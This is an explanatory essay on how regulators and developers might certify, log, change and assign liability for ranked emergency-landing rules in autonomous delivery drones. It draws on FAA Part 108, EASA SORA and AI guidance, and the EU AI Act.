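The duty to intervene may be less effective than it seems. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry groups object that coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system and could not fly the aircraft by hand. The FAA reasons that the pilot's role will keep shrinking as the industry relies more on technology (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). If the link fails, a coordinator cannot intervene at all. The proposal therefore leaves the hardest choices to the software and sets no standard for them.

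It would also change who gives way. Drones would yield to manned aircraft that broadcast their position, but in some areas manned aircraft that do not broadcast would have to yield to drones. The Federal Register (2026) notice that reopened comments on this subject cites a separate clause requiring drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft in the controlled airspace around busy airports. Elsewhere, a drone might have right of way over an aircraft that it cannot detect and whose pilot has not seen the drone. A rule layer should rank avoiding a collision above any right of way, but a drone can apply that rule only if its sensors detect the other aircraft.

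Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet industry standards instead of obtaining full design approval (type certification). Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* asks who would validate such a declaration. This question matters more for a rule layer, because a design can comply with ASTM F3269 regardless of the order of priority its maker chooses.

The way a regulator defines failure can also influence the rules. When the FAA (2022) set type-certification criteria for one drone, a commenter asked it to distinguish "loss of flight" from "loss of control". A drone that deliberately ditches in a river ends its flight under control. If the authority counts this as a failure equivalent to a crash, the manufacturer has a reason to make the drone try to fly home instead.

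### European categories and the SORA target

European law sorts drone flights into three categories. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no prior authorisation. In the "specific" category, the operator normally assesses the risk and applies for authorisation. The "certified" category requires certification of the aircraft, the operator and the remote pilot, as applicable, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)652* (2022). A small delivery drone crossing a town out of its pilot's sight would usually be in the specific category.

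The usual assessment there is SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) contains version 2.5, which has a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. SORA requires the operator to have written emergency procedures and an emergency response plan, and to define the space the drone will use and a buffer on the ground around it.

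The forced-landing figures from an earlier section illustrate what this target can be used to decide. If each flight lasts 15 minutes and one in 10,000 ends in a forced landing, there is one forced landing per 2,500 flight hours.

| Outcome of each forced landing | Expected casualties per landing | Per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the car park | 0.00057 | 0.23 |
| Heads for the field | 0.00096 | 0.38 |
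| Falls on the housing | 0.0048 | 1.9 |

These illustrative figures include serious injuries, so the number of deaths would be lower. A limit of one per million hours could rule out letting the drone fall on the housing, but it allows either landing site. SORA limits the total risk, and the developer decides which strangers will bear it.

A rule layer may also conflict with the drone's approval. If the only empty ground lies outside the approved space and its buffer, a drone that diverts there protects people but breaks the conditions of its approval. The developer should find such sites before applying, then include them in the approved space or ask for a written exception.

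National authorities can check design claims themselves or name a third party to do so. Under EASA's *AMC & GM to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2023), they could also ask EASA to check a design that required less than the highest level of proof. A rule layer is a good reason to ask EASA, since few national authorities will have examined one before.

### EASA's guidance on artificial intelligence

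In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists ethics and societal acceptance, by which it means fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence, among four themes for judging artificial intelligence. It also divides systems into levels: at Level 1 the software assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention, as a drone does after losing its link.

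Level 3 has the least settled guidance. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of its non-binding concept paper that covers operations with no person present, and took comments until 12 August. According to Bailey in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, EASA's first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07 from November 2025, prepares for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming". Those are Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

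A rule layer might not count as artificial intelligence. The June draft, *Proposed Issue 03*, includes symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. A blog post on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), explains that EASA separates this from ordinary programs in which people have written every rule into traceable code. On that reading, a short ranked policy would be ordinary software, while a layer that infers new facts from a knowledge base would be AI. The camera software that finds people would almost certainly be AI too. A developer might therefore need different kinds of evidence for the camera software and for the rules that use its output.

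According to the same post, every AI application would need an ethics assessment, however minor its function. But an assessment examines a system's effects on people, so a developer could complete one for a drone that has only fixed failsafes.

The post also describes a proposed credit for "net safety benefit", under which a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for a slightly lower level of assurance. A rule layer that prevents casualties might qualify, but the authority should also count the harm from false activations, which can cancel the benefit.

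### The AI Act and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act applies to drones indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the main EU aviation regulation so that aviation rules have to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, but they don't set an order in which a machine should protect people, property and itself. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to them.

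The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI inside regulated products. Most of the duties will bind drone makers only when aviation rules include them, so August 2028 is not the deadline for those duties.

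### The file a developer would submit

No authority has published a form for an ethical rule set, but EASA's 2026 paper suggests questions for applicants about a system's purpose, limits, evidence, human role and monitoring in service. For the delivery drone on the riverside route, the answers could make up a file like this.

| Part of the file | Contents | Warning sign for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
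| Rules and authors | Each rule, its principle, the source of its numbers, and who approved it in what role | A distance or rank that nobody can explain |
| Claims and evidence | Proofs, simulations, flights and surveys, each attached to a claim | A claim that depends on the developer's word |
| Known gaps | Emergencies without a rule, people the camera misses, disagreements among those consulted | An empty page |
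| Operating limits | Places, hours and weather in which the evidence holds | Limits wider than the test conditions |
| Human role | Who receives alerts, who can override, and what happens if nobody answers | A duty that nobody could perform in the time available |
| Change plan | Which changes need new approval, and how the team tests and reverses them | A way to alter the ranking as a routine update |

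EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the reliance on the system. It accepts in its paper that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies the tool's output. A team could therefore use a language model to draft test scenarios without proving the model reliable, if people check every scenario. The camera needs much more evidence because nobody will check its output during a forced landing.

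### From a claim to its evidence

A reviewer should be able to trace each claim to a test result. For example, the file might contain the claim that the drone lands on an occupied site in fewer than 1 in 100 forced landings when a clear site is within reach, along with three ways this could go wrong.

The software might choose the wrong site even when its information is correct. A model checker has compared its choices for every combination of sites with an order of priority that a second person took from the approved document. Such errors therefore add nothing to the failure rate if the drone carries exactly the version that the team checked.

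The camera might miss somebody. If 5% of apparently suitable sites are occupied and the camera misses one person in ten, this adds 0.5%. Finally, the aircraft might come down in the wrong place. A run of 1,000 independent landings without such an error supports an upper limit of about 0.3%. The total is

0 + 0.5% + 0.3% = 0.8%

The claim holds narrowly. It fails if the camera misses one person in five at dusk, which raises the total to 1.3%, or if twice as many sites are occupied on a sunny Sunday. The developer then has to fit a better camera, plan a quieter route or accept an operating limit. The limits in the file therefore come from the evidence, and a reviewer who doubts one number can see what depends on it.

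This argument doesn't cover a person who walks onto the site during the last few seconds. The Safe2Ditch flights didn't test that case, so a developer relying on them would have to list it as a known gap. The file should describe the temporary protection, such as an alarm and a sideways manoeuvre, and the test that would close the gap.

### What an investigator needs from the drone

Under the proposed Part 108, operators would record each flight's time, path, landing place and staff, and any mechanical problems. They would also report unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, and any damage above $500. An investigator could use these records to establish that a drone landed on a lawn, but not to find out why it landed there instead of in the river.

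*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) explains why a system's reason for an action matters. A car may break the speed limit because its software has the wrong limit in memory, or because it calculates that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The speed is the same in both cases, but the first requires correcting the data, while the second raises a question about the rules. The paper also reports that most existing standards have little or nothing on autonomy or uncertainty.

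The decision log described in the flight-control section covers the candidate actions, the reasons for rejecting them and the aircraft's response. An investigator also needs the sensor readings, stored separately from the software's conclusions. If the drone stores only the conclusion that a river is clear, for example, an investigator can't check the image for a swimmer the software missed.

Six drones came down on the boardwalk at the Sydney light show of May 2026, and the investigation is unfinished. SkyMagic's account allows for either a failsafe landing or a motor shutdown at the geofence. To learn which happened to those six, the investigators need records of each drone's flight mode, the trigger for each mode change and the time of the pilots' stop command. To check the company's explanation, they also need the drones' estimates of their position error and a recording of radio activity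 around the harbour.

A record from before take-off was decisive in the Orlando case because it showed that the pilot had not moved the geofence to match the misplaced show area. A log of sensor readings and motor commands would not reveal such a mistake. The drone should save its settings, maps and rule version at the start of every flight, with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them.

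An investigator can then replay the decision on the ground by running the same rule version with the same readings and settings. If the replay selects the river but the drone selected the lawn, the log is incomplete or something interfered with the software. If the replay also selects the lawn, the investigator can change one fact at a time to see which one determined the choice.

None of this takes much storage. At 2 kilobytes per decision and ten decisions a second, a 30-minute flight produces 36 megabytes, without images. Keeping the data safe is harder, since most of the drones that fell in Sydney ended up in the water. A delivery drone should send a short summary by radio while the link works and keep the full record in waterproof memory. It can also encrypt video of the last minute so that only an investigator can open it, and delete the video after an uneventful flight.

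### Changing a rule without surprising anyone

Suppose that after a near miss, the team wants to increase the minimum distance between a landing point and the nearest person from 10 to 15 metres. The change would also rule out some landing sites, and in a narrow park it may leave the drone with none.

The team first repeats the checks for conflicts and gaps and the proof of the ranking. It then runs the old and new rules on the whole scenario catalogue and lists every case in which the drone's choice changes. Suppose 37 of 400 scenarios change: in 30 the drone chooses the river instead of the lawn, in five it flies to a more distant site, and in two it finds no permitted site and uses the ranked fallback. The people who approved the original rule should examine all 37, starting with the last seven, where a rule meant to protect bystanders may have increased the danger to them.

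The team next tests the new version of the rule on scenarios that the developers have never seen, then on ordinary flights where it only records its choices. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's draft allows for "shadow operations" of this kind. The team can then install it on a small part of the fleet, with the old version ready to restore. Every log has to identify the version used, or an investigator may replay the wrong one.

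The authority and the developer should agree in advance which changes need new approval. A correction that makes the code follow an approved rule could need only a notice and the test results. Changing a rank, a distance or a weight changes who bears the risk, so whoever approved the original value should review the change, however small. If a fault is too dangerous to leave in place during this process, the operator can ground the fleet or restrict its routes.

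### Who answers for a choice made as programmed

After an accident, the log can narrow down where responsibility lies. Suppose that a drone has landed on the lawn and injured a walker.

| What the evidence shows | Source of the harm | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| The camera missed the walker | The sensor, or its use in unsuitable conditions | Manufacturer, or the operator if it ignored a limit |
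| The software knew about the walker but broke its ranking | The code | Manufacturer |
| The operator had loaded an outdated map | The settings | Operator |
| The facts were correct and the software followed its ranking | The rules | Those who wrote and approved them |

The first three cases resemble ordinary accidents. In uniAKTUELL's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), Sebastiano Panichella, a computer scientist at the University of Bern, holds users responsible if they misuse a system and manufacturers responsible if their design or technology is at fault. In the same interview, the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss says she does not think current machines can be responsible themselves. To be responsible, they would have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of their actions and make independent decisions.

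The last row is harder because nobody has misused the drone and no part has failed. One response is to treat a bad rule as bad design and hold the manufacturer responsible, since it knows the software best and can include the cost of accidents in its price. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive supports this approach by treating software as a product and making manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court would still have to decide whether a rule that injures one person to spare several others is a defect. The directive also gives manufacturers a defence if the defect results from complying with a legal requirement, which could apply if an authority prescribes the ranking.

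The specialists who write the rules should explain their reasons. They should not be personally liable for honest advice, because few would then agree to sign a rule set, and anonymous rules would be worse.

An operator chooses the route and earns money from the flight, so it has a strong duty to compensate anyone hurt. But blame for an individual employee should depend on whether that person had the information, time and authority to choose something else. The proposed Part 108 would make an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, and a coordinator would watch the flights. If a coordinator has seven seconds and only one option on the screen, approving it is poor grounds for blame.

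The authority must answer for the level of risk it accepted on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Because suing an authority is often difficult, the authority should publish the ranking and the reasons for it before flights begin. EASA's 2026 paper tells authorities to ask who remains responsible under advanced automation, but leaves the answer to them.

Separating compensation from blame helps, because an injured walker should not have to wait while four organisations argue over what a log shows. The operator's insurer could pay first and recover the money from the manufacturer if the evidence suggests it was at fault. The inquiry into the rule can take longer, and it may conclude that the rule should change even though everyone acted reasonably.

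### A reaction or a decision made in advance

Supporters can argue that written rules make responsibility clearer. A pilot in an emergency may be unable to explain a choice afterwards, and a trained neural network contains no written rule for investigators to examine. A ranked policy has authors, dates and reasons. Anyone can ask before the first flight why the drone ranks a power line above a road, and the authors can correct the order before somebody gets hurt.

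The same clarity creates a difficulty for the people who write the rules. People readily forgive a pilot who has three seconds to react, swerves away from a crowd and hits someone else. If a drone makes the same manoeuvre, it is following a rule whose designer may have had three years to think and knew that the rule might one day lead to a stranger being injured. Some legal systems may judge the designer's decision severely. Fisher and colleagues note that, when they wrote, German law did not allow drivers to exceed speed limits even to save a life, on the grounds that nobody may endanger one person to rescue another.

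A fixed failsafe is also a decision made in advance, with less thought about who might be underneath, so leaving out the rule layer does not avoid the problem. The designer of a rule layer can at least consult people and compare alternatives, and normally does not know who will be in danger. A rule that lowers everyone's risk, as judged before the flight, is easier to defend than a choice to harm a particular person.

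That defence weakens when the same people are always in danger. If the emergency site for every route is one allotment, the designer knows who will be there, even without knowing their names. The designer also has time to consider more options. A pilot whose motor fails over housing has to choose among the places within reach, whereas a designer who finds that every landing on a route would endanger someone can move the route, restrict its hours or decide not to fly it.
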